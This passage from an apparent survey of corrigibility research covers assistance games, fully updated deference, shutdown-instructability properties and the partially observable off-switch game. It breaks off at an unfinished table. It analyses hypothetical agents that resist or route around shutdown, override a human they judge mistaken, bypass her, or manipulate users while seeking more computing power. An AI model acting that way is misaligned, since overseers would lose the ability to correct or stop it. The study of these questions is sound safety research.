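R's current belief equals the average of the beliefs it might hold after the answer, weighted by how likely it thinks each answer is. R starts with a probability of 0.7 for clutter, so it cannot choose a question that it expects to raise that probability.

The reply fails in the third row because R uses one model to predict H's answer and another to interpret it. R now gives clutter a probability of only 0.7, yet it expects to be certain of clutter later. Critics of this example say that nobody would deliberately build such an agent, and that standard methods use a single model for both. A designer could still build one by accident, for instance by adding an accurate predictor of human behaviour to a system that takes people at their word. In the fourth row, H's answer creates the goal, so R has no earlier fact to discover.

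The reply therefore holds if θ is fixed before R acts and R uses the same model to predict H's behaviour and to learn from it. Even then, the reply rules out only one motive. The builder in the first example meets both conditions but still deceives its buyer, because it expects her response to be informative.

### Preferences that change

The Bayesian reply no longer applies if R can change what H actually wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to cover this. θ becomes part of what moves from step to step, with transition probabilities

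T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

so R's action a can affect both the next world state s′ and H's next reward parameter θ′. The same event can then have different values under θ and θ′, and the model does not specify which of them R should use.

In one example, R can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first is worth −100 to him, but once he believes, each further one is worth +100. Suppose leaving him alone is worth 0. If R scores each step by what Bob wants at that step, showing him three theories is worth −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so R converts him. If R scores every step by what Bob wanted at the start, it leaves him alone. But with this second rule, if Bob is already a believer when R first meets him, R keeps him one and converts him back if he ever loses interest.

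Asking Bob doesn't help, because he would answer sincerely both before and after his preferences change. Learning more about him wouldn't help either, because Carroll and colleagues assume that R already knows all his possible reward functions and how they change.

Their second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows that serving a person's original wishes can also harm him. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it until an assistant motivates him. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life, which is worth −10 to him at every step. An assistant that maximises his original reward makes him a poet and keeps him one.

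Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each one either permits harmful influence in some cases or leaves R able to do very little:

| Which reward R serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| H's reward at each moment | R changes her into someone easier to please |
| Her reward at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Her reward at the start | R holds her to old wishes, as with Derek |
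| The rewards she would have had without R | R cannot help her to develop further, and Derek still becomes a poet |
| Her reward at each moment, provided R leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | Often R may do nothing at all |
| Her reward for the next step only | R ignores later harm and is less capable |
| One reward function that the designers consider correct | They have to choose it, and pursuing it may still lead her away from it |
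| None in particular: R must do at least as well as inaction under every reward function she could have | With Bob, only inaction qualifies |

Changing how far ahead R plans doesn't remove the problem either. Converting Bob increases the reward only from the third step, so an R that looked one or two steps ahead would have no reason to do it. But clickbait gets a click immediately and loses the user's trust later, so R has a reason to avoid it only if it plans further ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, R will always choose to change H's preferences if it plans far enough ahead and tries to satisfy whatever preferences she has at each moment. The main condition is that she can be more satisfied on average with the new preferences than with the old ones.

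A natural technical fix is to make θ part of the world state and use a single reward function that depends on it. If that function scores each step by H's current θ, it is the first objective in the table. Otherwise, someone still has to decide how much weight to give the earlier and later versions of H.

We can't make that decision from the mathematics alone, because Bob's numbers would also fit a child who hates practising the piano and later loves it, and many people would want R to encourage the child. Some apparent changes in preference are easier to handle. If H throws out her letters after learning that they are photocopies, her beliefs have changed, but a fixed θ still describes her preferences. Carroll and colleagues think that changes of belief generally should not count as changes of reward, though they doubt that anyone can reliably separate the two. They point out that people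 often help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of changing preferences, and they hope that an AI assistant could do the same.

### Several people and one agent

When R assists several people, it has to combine their differing preferences, even if those preferences never change. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) gives each of N humans her own reward function, which R does not know. R maximises some combination of these functions, usually the sum. Each human cares only about her own reward, so she no longer shares R's goal and may gain by misleading it.

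Suppose two housemates show R what temperature they like, and R sets the heating to the average. The first shows 18 degrees and the second wants 22. If the second is honest, she gets 20, but if she shows 26, she gets 22. The first can then reply by showing 10, which brings the average back to 18. In general, with N people, someone who wants R to match a target can demonstrate N times the target minus the sum of what the others demonstrate.

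A common form of inverse reinforcement learning has the same weakness, because it finds a reward function whose best behaviour matches the average of the demonstrations. In Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), a follow-up also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, the best misleading demonstration is quick to compute, so computational difficulty does not prevent people from using one.

In 1973 Allan Gibbard proved that if a procedure for making a group decision has more than two possible outcomes, involves no chance and has no dictator, then at least one participant lacks a strategy that is best whatever the others do. Fickinger and colleagues apply the theorem by treating each demonstration as a vote and R's behaviour as the result. Allowing chance helps little, because Gibbard later proved that the only procedures without this problem are random mixtures of procedures that limit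 the outcomes to two and procedures that let a single person choose.

Unlike a vote, a demonstration can have consequences for the person who gives it. Suppose H values three dishes at 10, 9 and 0. She picks one and eats it for w days, and then R picks a dish for everyone for one day. If she pretends to prefer another dish, she loses at least w, and she gains at most 10 by influencing R's choice. If w is greater than 10, she does best by being honest, whatever rule R uses and whatever the others do. In general, w must exceed the largest possible reward divided by the smallest gap between anyone's best option and her next best.

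A smaller loss from lying also helps. Suppose three people vote on three dishes, with ties settled at random, and H values the dishes at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the others vote for her second and third choices, an honest vote produces a three-way tie worth 0.33 to her on average, while voting for her second choice secures 0.4. If she also has to eat a portion of whatever she votes for, lying gains her 0.07 from the vote but loses her 0.1 on the portion. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that this requirement reduces the share of possible preferences that give someone a reason to lie from one third to one ninth.

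Their real-world case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. In less than a day, pranksters had trained it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks would have had consequences for the writers. But the protection weakens as R's decisions become more important. If R's dish stayed on the menu for 100 days, H would have to eat her own choice for more than 1,000 days to guarantee honesty.

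Requiring honest behaviour also rules out the kind of teaching that helped in the paperclip example. With several people, R can't easily tell such teaching from exaggeration.

Even if everyone is completely honest, R may not learn enough about their preferences. Suppose one person values three dishes at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle dish gives the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues therefore have R let people choose repeatedly and grant each dish to each person only once. Since people prefer to have their favourites sooner, the order of their choices reveals their full ranking. A ranking still doesn't show how strong the preferences are, and in the worst case the best possible total exceeds the one R achieves by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of options.

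### Several agents and one human

In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) extend the off-switch game to two agents. Each agent can take one of two actions or let H choose between them. The pair counts as corrigible if the game has only one Nash equilibrium and both agents let H choose in it. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

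If each agent's best action doesn't depend on what the other does, the results resemble those for a single agent. The results are less predictable if the agents think they may be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each agent's best action depends on the other's. With some beliefs, an agent is then less inclined to consult H when she is more rational. Dable-Heath and colleagues found this by computing equilibria for particular games, which shows that the effect can occur but not how common it is.

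They also consider an agent that defends a computer network against an attacker and can ask H for instructions. As in the original off-switch game, an unsure defender has a reason to ask a rational H who shares its goal, but gains nothing by asking one who answers at random. When more actions are possible, an H who makes mistakes has to be more reliable for the defender to consult her.

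## How the incentive to accept shutdown is lost, and proposed repairs

In the off-switch game, R leaves its switch alone because H's decision might change what R does. R loses that reason if it becomes so sure of H's preferences that nothing she says would change its choice, or if a mistake in its design makes the same action look best whatever she wants. Researchers have therefore looked for designs in which R still shuts down when it learns nothing useful from H's command.

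### Fully updated deference

The best-known objection to relying on R's uncertainty goes by the name of fully updated deference. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as MIRI's answer to Russell's group at Berkeley. The argument appears in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, and rests on these premises:

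1. R wants to maximise H's true utility function but does not know which of several candidates that is.
2. No single outcome is close to the best under every candidate.
3. H knows the true function, and what she would do without R is fairly good by its standard.
4. If R stays on, it can learn the true function by observing her.
5. Once R has learned it, R can serve it better than she can.

Suppose R considers three candidates equally likely and has begun to act on one of them when it sees its programmers walking towards the off-switch. It concludes that this candidate is wrong, which leaves the other two with a probability of one half each. As invented numbers, suppose the best compromise between them is worth 50 under either, and that if R shuts down, people will achieve an outcome worth 70 under the true one. R therefore prefers shutting down to compromising. But it could also avoid shutdown,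 study people until it knows which candidate is right, and then achieve an outcome worth 100. It will resist as long as resisting and learning together reduce that value by less than 30.

R doesn't need to have learned anything yet. If it expects to learn more later, it already has a reason to stay on.

Designers might try to block this by making R's uncertainty impossible to resolve. According to Arbital, this would defeat its own purpose. R defers only because it believes people's behaviour depends on the true function, so it can also learn the function by watching them. If R could learn nothing from their behaviour, it would have no reason to defer and would maximise the average of the candidate functions.

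The argument is strongest when shutdown is permanent. If H can stop a single action and leave R running, R can obey her and go on learning. But R may lose its reason to wait even then. Suppose that in the box example H makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, and let p be R's probability that the papers are clutter. The expected rewards are

waiting: 0.95 × 10p − 0.05 × 20(1 − p) = 10.5p − 1

acting at once: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

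These are equal when p is 19/19.5, or about 97.4%. If R is surer than this, it throws the papers out without waiting.

At 97.4%, the odds that the papers are clutter are 38 to 1. H is 19 times as likely to stop R if they are keepsakes as if they are clutter (0.95 against 0.05), so a command to stop would lower the odds to 2 to 1, a probability of 2/3. At that probability, throwing the papers out and leaving them are worth the same. If R started out more than 97.4% sure, her command would make it less sure, but it would still want to throw the papers out.

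R can become this confident quickly. With β = 7.2, each similar box that H throws out multiplies the odds of clutter by 4. Starting from 70%, R is 90.3% sure after one box, 97.39% sure after two and 99.3% sure after three. It still waits after the second box but not after the third.

Defenders of assistance games reply that R does no harm by ignoring H if its beliefs are correct. When the probability of clutter is 99.3%, acting at once is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.4, so H does better on average if R acts. Critics respond that R may be just as confident when it is wrong. Suppose H's husband threw out the three boxes and R mistook him for her. His choices are no evidence of her preferences, so the true probability of clutter is still 70%. Acting at once is then worth only 1 and waiting is worth 6.35, but R is still 99.3% sure and throws the papers out.

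The underlying dispute is whether anyone can give R a prior and a human model that will lead it to the right preferences. If someone could, according to Arbital, we could let R learn as fast as possible and would hardly need to correct it. If nobody can, R will eventually settle on the wrong preferences and resist correction like an agent with a fixed goal. It will also resist any attempt to replace its prior, because with a different prior it would learn to serve something else.

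Any design can contain mistakes, and people want an off-switch mainly as protection against them. Here a mistake in the prior or the human model removes that protection, even though the updating is not at fault. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, so it has a reason to ask about colours, but no reason to ask whether anyone wants the paperclips.

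### A sign error in the reward function

R can lose its incentive to accept shutdown without learning anything. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) describes a game in which R chooses between a risky action and a safe one. The value of the risky action depends on θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. H knows θ and can tell R which action to take. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes R calculate the reward for the risky action as 2 + 52θ instead of 2 − 52θ.

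| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true reward | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as a faulty R calculates it | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |

A faulty R is still uncertain about θ and treats H's orders as evidence. But the risky action looks better to it under both values of θ, so no order can change its choice. In 5% of games, R is faulty and θ is 1, and H loses 50, which lowers her average reward by 2.5. She gains at most 2 in any other game, so her average is negative whatever she does.

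Suppose H can also order R to switch off after R has chosen the risky action but before any harm follows. A faulty R is certain that the risky action is good, and switching off is worth 0, so R ignores this order too.

A mechanism that forces R to obey the shutdown order would help. H could then always ask for the safe action and switch R off if it did anything else. She would get a reward of 1 from a working R and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if R can reach its goal by a route where the switch does not work, a faulty R will take it, and H's average reward will be negative again.

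Carey also tries two patches like those that Soares and colleagues examined. A large reward for shutting down again makes R shut down when nothing is wrong. If R instead receives compensation for what it loses by shutting down, tiny differences determine whether it avoids the switch. R leaves the switch alone if avoiding it would leave R slightly worse off, but avoids it if doing so brings a slight gain, perhaps because R can use the switch's parts for something else.

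Testing may not reveal the fault either. In Milli and colleagues' test, R obeys its first few orders and then checks whether its model would have predicted them. Suppose R's model cannot distinguish between two actions, and R always performs the worse one. H keeps ordering the better one, but R finds that its model predicted every order, so it passes the test and continues to perform the worse action. R therefore never shuts down if shutting down is the better action.

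Carey argues that a small separate module, simple enough for people to verify, should override R when H orders a shutdown, so that shutdown does not depend on getting the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all exactly right. R should have no incentive to remove this module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks designers could describe such a system as an assistance game but does not construct one.

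### Three assumptions of the off-switch game

An R with no programming errors may also refuse to shut down if the game becomes slightly more realistic. Freedman and Gleave relax three of the game's assumptions, one at a time, in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*.

The original game lasts one round, so R gives up no later opportunities by switching off. Suppose instead that the game lasts 100 rounds and R can do either of two jobs. R proposes one of them, and H tells it to switch off. R correctly infers that this job would do harm. But the other job might be useful in the remaining 99 rounds, so R disobeys the order, stays on without doing anything this round, and proposes the other job in the next.

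Freedman and Gleave solve this by giving H a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves R on. If she tells R to switch off when she could have told it to wait, R infers that the other job isn't worth doing either. This inference is sound only if H already knows the value of everything R might propose later.

The theorem about waiting also assumes that H is rational. Over many rounds, R may ask her to approve a long plan, and longer plans are harder to judge. If she has a 5% chance of misjudging each step, and a single mistake leads her to the wrong decision, she would decide wrongly on about 40% of ten-step plans. With the payoffs of the box example, an R that is 90% sure of its plan tolerates an error rate of up to 18%, so it would let her decide about one step but not about all ten.

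R could ask H only about simple steps, one at a time. A commenter on the post objects that small steps are not always easy to judge, since few people could tell what would happen if R sent a particular string of bits over the internet. The commenter also thinks H's mistakes matter less than mistakes in R's model of her, because R can still learn what she wants if it knows exactly how she tends to go wrong.

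Asking about every step also takes H's time, which the original game doesn't count as a loss. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to switch off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would never do anything its owner didn't want, but it would be practically useless. If the game does count H's time as a loss, the best R sometimes acts without asking. The off-switch game doesn't distinguish between acting without asking and disabling the switch, but an R that doesn't ask may still shut down when H tells it to.

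An R that is certain of a rational H's preferences is indifferent about deferring to her when messages carry no penalty. Benavoli and colleagues show that if each message carries even a small penalty, R never defers. They conclude that a person who wants to keep control should not penalise R for consulting her.

Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree. They observe that their agents typically fail by pausing or looking for more information, and are unlikely to do what H has just rejected. That could be enough to prevent a catastrophe. The R that sits out a round fails in this way, but an R that overrules H because it thinks she has made a mistake does not, and neither does Carey's faulty agent. Freedman and Gleave leave open how much corrigibility would be enough and whether anyone can put a limit on the harm.

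### Being right and being obedient

The problem is difficult partly because "corrigible" can mean several things. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) distinguish these meanings using a model in which R acts, H either asks it to shut down or does not, and R acts again. R may be unable to shut down by then, for example because it has built other agents that will carry on. A utility of 0 is neutral for H.

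| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Obedience | If H asked for shutdown, whatever the circumstances, R and any agents it had built would shut down |
| Vigilance | H asks for shutdown whenever, given what she knows, it would be better for her than letting R continue |
| Caution | Shutting R down would leave H with an expected utility of at least 0 |
| Shutdown instructability | R is obedient and cautious, and makes sure that H is vigilant |
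| Shutdown alignment | R shuts down whenever this is better for H, given what she knows, whether or not she asks |
| Non-obstruction | If H's preferences and behaviour changed in specified ways, she would still do at least as well with R as with R shut down |

Caution rules out cases in which R is obedient and H is vigilant, but R has made itself indispensable. For example, if R moved H's medicines into a cupboard that only R could open, H would be right not to switch R off.

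A shutdown instructable R gives H an expected utility of at least 0. H asks for shutdown whenever it would be better for her, and R obeys. In every other case, letting R continue is at least as good for her as shutdown. Her expected utility is therefore at least what it would be if R always shut down, which caution ensures is at least 0. The same bound holds for a cautious and shutdown aligned R, because it shuts down in all the same cases without H needing to ask.

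Carey and Everitt use a chatbot to show why that guarantee is not enough for control. The user may or may not enjoy talking to it. One version lets her make up her own mind and then obeys her. A second version manipulates her into asking for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. The second version is shutdown aligned, because it stops whenever she would be better off without it. But it fails the test of non-obstruction, because if she came to want simply to be obeyed, it would be worth −1 to her and shutdown would be worth 0.

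They prove that R is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it passes this test for every change in H's preferences and behaviour that leaves her vigilant. This helps clarify the dispute about fully updated deference. An R that knows H's preferences and overrides her mistakes can be shutdown aligned, and its defenders need to claim only that. But it isn't obedient, so it does not protect her if she comes to want something it did not expect.

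Carey and Everitt also prove that R, the agent in an assistance game, is shutdown aligned if it knows H's preferences and everything she has observed, it controls whether it shuts down, and H never asks for shutdown unnecessarily. If R is uncertain, it may have to keep H vigilant and obey her shutdown requests to be shutdown aligned. This holds when R is cautious, can reliably shut down but does not always do so, and can never rule out that shutdown is best when H asks for it or is not vigilant.

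Even a shutdown instructable R can manipulate H about other matters if it does enough good at the same time. Carey and Everitt's example is an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

They propose having R maximise any reward function subject to the three requirements of shutdown instructability. They acknowledge that this is difficult because vigilance and caution both depend on H's true utility function. Designers who knew that function could have R maximise it and would have much less need for a switch. It might be possible to approximate both requirements. Other AI systems could debate R's plans in front of H to keep her informed, and a penalty for irreversible actions could make R more cautious.

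### Preparing for a press without causing one

An agent made indifferent to its switch, as in Soares and colleagues' design, has no incentive to prevent a press, but it also makes no preparations for one. Jessica Taylor proposed a version in 2016, called causal indifference, that corrects this. As Carey and Everitt present it, R maximises

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

Here "do" means that R treats H's decision as fixed from outside, so it can neither influence the decision nor learn from it. In Soares and colleagues' coin example, the coin is now worth 5 with or without the arm that presses the button on tails, so R has no reason to build the arm. R also has a reason to make the heavy machinery stop when H presses the switch, because the second term penalises machinery that keeps running.

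Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference produces a shutdown instructable R if the penalty for not shutting down is large enough and at least one obedient policy exists. They must also assume that the resulting R is cautious and leaves H vigilant. This is a strong assumption, because R has no incentive to tell her what she needs to know to decide well.

### Ranking deference above the task

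Another approach is to reward deference directly instead of relying on R to find it useful. In Nayebi (2025), *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, R maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, listed here from the largest weight to the smallest:

1. Deference is +1 if R waits for H's decision and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off.
2. Access to the switch carries a penalty if R changes the probability that the switch works.
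3. Truthfulness is +1 if everything R tells H is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact carries a penalty if R changes how well it could still achieve a range of other goals.
5. The task utility is H's ordinary reward, which must lie between −B and B.

In the box example, rewards lie between −20 and 20. Suppose the task has a weight of 1 and we ignore the three utilities in the middle of the list. Waiting gets a deference score 2 higher than acting does, while acting can improve the task reward by at most 40. Any deference weight above 20 therefore makes R wait, even if it is 99.3% sure that the papers are clutter. The full conditions require a larger weight, so that R can't make up for a lack of deference with gains on the other utilities. If the task reward had no upper limit, no fixed weight would be large enough.

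Nayebi proves that in a single round, this R always waits for H, however often H makes mistakes and whatever each of them knows. This protects H against an R that is confident but wrong. It also means the self-driving car would have to wait for the toddler's decision. The proof that H benefits assumes that she is vigilant and that shutdown does her no harm on average. If she approves harmful actions, even a perfectly corrigible R can carry them out.

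The rules of Nayebi's game also guarantee that R shuts down if it has waited and H tells it to. The theorem therefore shows that R would leave the decision to her, but it doesn't show that R would obey an order it could ignore.

A real agent would have to learn these utilities from data. For a single round, Nayebi proves that the probability of R acting without permission, lying or doing something hard to reverse is at most Cε. Here ε combines errors in the learned utilities with errors in planning, and C gets smaller as the designers increase the gaps between the weights. For example, if C is 0.3 and ε is 0.1, the probability is at most 3%. But ε depends on the largest error R makes in any situation, not on its average error, so a sign error in the deference utility, like the one in Carey's game, could make the bound useless.

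Nayebi extends the result to many rounds, but one of the conditions, as printed, can hold only if the discount factor is below 0.1, which means a reward in the next round counts for less than a tenth of the same reward now. An agent that plans ahead needs a much higher discount factor. Nayebi also proves that if someone tampers with the agent, no general method can determine whether the altered version will ever misbehave, although checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

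### Incomplete preferences and strict priorities

Benavoli and colleagues argue that R needs uncertainty, a way to represent incomplete preferences, and a strict priority for shutdown. They confirm the original result for an R that learns H's preferences from her choices: if H makes mistakes, R defers to her only if it is unsure of those preferences.

In each of 1,000 simulated games, the agent learned the human's utility function from 30 noisy choices. An agent that kept only its single best estimate of the function never deferred to the human. Agents that kept a probability distribution over possible functions sometimes did, and how they approximated the distribution made little difference.

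H's preferences are incomplete if she does not rank every pair of options. Suppose one hotel scores 8 for comfort and 2 for price, and another scores 3 and 7. If she weights comfort by w and price by 1 − w, she prefers the first hotel when w is above 0.5. But she may have no settled weight. If R makes her choose, she may pick the first hotel one day and the second the next. R would mistake this for noise and trust her judgement less, although she has made no mistake. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an R with no uncertainty would then never defer to her.

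Their remedy is to let H reply that she cannot rank the options. People who compare responses for language-model training usually can't give this answer. R then describes her preferences with several utility functions and rejects an option only if another is clearly better. If H is rational, R has no better option than deferring. This is weaker than the original theorem, in which an uncertain R does strictly better by deferring. If H makes mistakes and R is certain of her preferences, R still does better by not deferring. Allowing for incomplete preferences therefore keeps R from mistaking indecision for error, but it does not solve the problem of fully updated deference.

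Benavoli and colleagues begin their proposal for shutdown itself by giving R a bonus for obeying H's instructions about whether to shut down. Suppose the bonus is 50 and each task is worth up to 20. With two tasks left, R can gain at most 40 by disobeying, so it shuts down when she tells it to. With three tasks left, it could gain 60, so it may not. A larger bonus only raises the number of remaining tasks at which R may disobey. An infinite bonus would prevent disobedience, but all obedient options would then have the same infinite value, so R would have no reason to prefer good work to bad.

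They therefore have R rank its options by whether they comply with H's command and consider the tasks only when options are tied. This ordering is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. They recommend building this rule into R instead of having R learn it. If the training examples left out whether H had asked for shutdown, R would learn to always shut down or never shut down, depending on which response was more common.

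Strict priorities cause trouble when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a rule against killing that ranks above every errand. Driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident, so R could never drive to fetch a coffee. They think shutdown is easier to handle because the command is clear and people can prepare for it, as they do when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. But an R that gave strict priority to the probability of a successful shutdown would still sacrifice any amount of useful work to make its switch slightly more reliable.

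Their model also fixes H's command before R acts. If R could influence the command, obeying would rank equally high whichever command she gave, so R's preference between commands would depend on the tasks. R can complete more tasks if it stays on, so it would have a reason to talk her out of pressing the switch.

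## When the human and the agent know different things

In the original off-switch game, H knows everything R knows, and also how much the action is worth. Real overseers are rarely in that position. H may know what she uses her papers for, while only R has looked inside the box. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, extends the game to such cases. In this version, R sometimes does best to bypass H, even though she is perfectly rational and R wants exactly what she wants.

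### A game in which each player sees part of the state

Chance first picks a state s from a prior that both players know. The state includes H's preferences and any facts that affect the value of the action. H and R each receive an observation, which may reveal only part of s. They then have the same options as in the original game. Both players receive u(s) if the action goes ahead and, in all the examples here, 0 if it doesn't.

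In the main example, H wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. R has either legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. Only H knows the version, and only R knows the type of code. All four combinations are equally likely.

| H's version | R has legacy code | R has modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

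Modern code crashes an old computer, while legacy code on a new one simply fails to delete the files.

If R always waits, H has to decide from the version alone. On version 1.0, running the code is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The overall expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Suppose R runs legacy code at once and waits only when it has modern code. H gives the same answers as before, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the only optimal policy pair. If the players could pool what they know, they would run the code only when it fitted the computer, and the expected payoff would be 2.

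The earlier theorem fails here because H no longer knows the value of the action. Her decisions are reasonable given what she knows, but they are always wrong when R has legacy code. She refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth 3, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth −1. Waiting is therefore worth −0.5 to R, while acting at once is worth 1. With modern code, her decisions are always right, so waiting is worth 2.5 and acting at once is worth 0.

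H loses nothing when R bypasses her in this example. The two plans differ only when she has version 1.0 and R has legacy code, and then being bypassed gains her 3. But this depends on the payoffs being right. Suppose that legacy code would also erase H's photographs on version 1.0, and that R's model leaves this out. R would still run the code without asking, although H would have refused. Garber and colleagues similarly argue that the payoff in such a model may not capture everything H cares about, so the policy that maximises it may not be best for her.

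### When one player knows everything the other knows

Garber and colleagues call R's observation redundant if someone who already has H's observation would learn nothing more about the state from it. They prove that there is then an optimal policy pair in which R always waits. If H's observation is redundant instead, there is an optimal pair in which R never waits. In both cases, the better-informed player can decide alone, because the other player has no extra information with which to correct its mistakes.

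Neither player has to know the whole state. Suppose nobody has looked inside the box of papers, but H remembers roughly when she packed it and R knows nothing about it. H may make the wrong decision, but R has no information to add, so R can leave the decision to her. The original off-switch game is a special case of this situation.

In the opposite case, R knows H's preferences and everything else she knows, so it loses nothing by never consulting her. This resembles fully updated deference. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models how to use limited human oversight and treats the effect of private information as directly relevant when an AI is more capable than its overseer.

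Giving H more information or R less can make R wait less often, even though these two results seem to suggest that either change would make R wait more often.

### How telling H more can make R wait less

In a variant of the file example, H has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and R has code of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

| H's version | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
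| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that H can see only the first digit of the version. If it is a 1, running the code is worth −0.5 on average with type A and −1 with type B, so she refuses. If it is a 2, she agrees. R's best policy is to wait with both types, and the expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now suppose H sees the full version number. She still refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 2.0, but she now also agrees on 1.1, where the code is worth 0.5 on average. This helps with type B, which earns 3 on version 1.1. It hurts with type A, which loses 2 there. R therefore waits with type B and runs type A at once:

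| What H sees | R's policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| First digit only | Always waits | 1 |
| Full version number | Always waits | 7/6 |
| Full version number | Runs type A at once, waits with type B | 4/3 |

H's extra information is useful even if R always waits, but it is more useful if R sometimes bypasses her.

The two players' policies together determine the states in which the code runs. If H sees the full version number, they can run the code in every state except the one worth −5. To do this, R runs type A on any version, and H stops type B on version 1.0. If H sees only the first digit, no pair of policies achieves this, because she cannot stop type B on 1.0 without also stopping it on 1.1. New information makes new sets of states possible, and the best of them may require R to wait more or less often than before.

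R can also wait less when it has less information. In another of Garber and colleagues' examples, R offers to fix the bugs in H's code. H is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. R sees how many bugs there are.

| H | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

If R can tell all three cases apart, it acts at once when there are many bugs and waits otherwise. When it waits, the novice agrees and the expert refuses, and R never does any harm. If R cannot distinguish "some" from "many", it acts at once in both cases, because waiting would give up the +2 that an expert with many bugs receives, and it waits only when there are few bugs. The expected payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3. Bypassing H can now hurt her, since an expert with some bugs loses 1 that she would have kept if R had waited.

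Although extra information has these unpredictable effects on waiting, it never lowers the payoff of an optimal pair of policies, as long as each player could recreate the old observation by discarding part of the new one or adding noise to it. Garber and colleagues derive this from a 2010 theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya.

### What H can infer when R waits

H can also learn from R's decision to wait. In the first file example, R waits only with modern code, so H can infer the type of code from a request for permission. She would give the same answers without this inference, however.

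It does make a difference in a game with two coins, adapted from another example by Garber and colleagues. H sees one coin and R sees the other. The action is worth 2 if the coins show different faces and −1 if they match. If R always waits, H learns nothing about R's coin. The action is worth 0.5 on average whichever face her own coin shows, so she always agrees and the expected payoff is 0.5.

R can do better by acting at once when its coin shows heads and waiting when it shows tails. When R waits, H knows that its coin shows tails, so she agrees only if hers shows heads:

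| H's coin | R's coin | What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | R acts at once | −1 |
| Heads | Tails | R waits and H agrees | +2 |
| Tails | Heads | R acts at once | +2 |
| Tails | Tails | R waits and H refuses | 0 |

The average is 0.75. R's waiting is informative only because R does not always wait. The plan also requires H to know R's policy, and the players could just as well have used the opposite code, with R waiting on heads.

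A real person might not draw such inferences. Garber and colleagues cite experiments in which people who could not coordinate beforehand usually reasoned only one or two steps ahead about one another, so they also study an H who decides from her own observation and ignores what R's waiting reveals. In the coin game, she always agrees and the payoff stays at 0.5. In the file and bug-fixing examples, she gives the same answers as a fully rational H, so R can still wait less often when she has more information or R has less.

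With this simpler H, more information can even reduce the payoff. Suppose she sees one of three numbers, R sees A or B, and the action has these values:

| H's number | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If H sees the exact number, she agrees on 1 and refuses on 2 and 3. R always waits, and the expected payoff is (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3. If she can see only whether the number is 3, she agrees on both 1 and 2, because they are worth 0.25 on average. R then waits when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, for an expected payoff of (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2.

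An H who understood R's policy could see the exact number and still get a payoff of 1/2. She would infer from R's waiting that it had seen A, and agree on both 1 and 2. But if she ignores what she could infer from R's waiting, R has a reason to keep information from her.

### Letting the players talk

If R bypasses H because she lacks information, letting R tell her what it knows should help. Garber and colleagues add a round of free messages before R acts. If R has a different message for every observation it might receive, there is an optimal policy pair in which R always waits. In the first file example, R reports whether the code is legacy or modern, H lets the code run only if it works on her computer, and the payoff reaches 2.

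The payoff also reaches 2 if H tells R which version she has, because R can then run the code exactly when it fits, without waiting. But the decision stays with H only when R informs her instead, so a designer who wants her to stay in control will care which of them shares information.

Partial communication can make R wait less than no communication. Suppose R has one of three programs, H has one of four computers, and all twelve combinations are equally likely:

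| H's computer | Program A | Program B | Program C |
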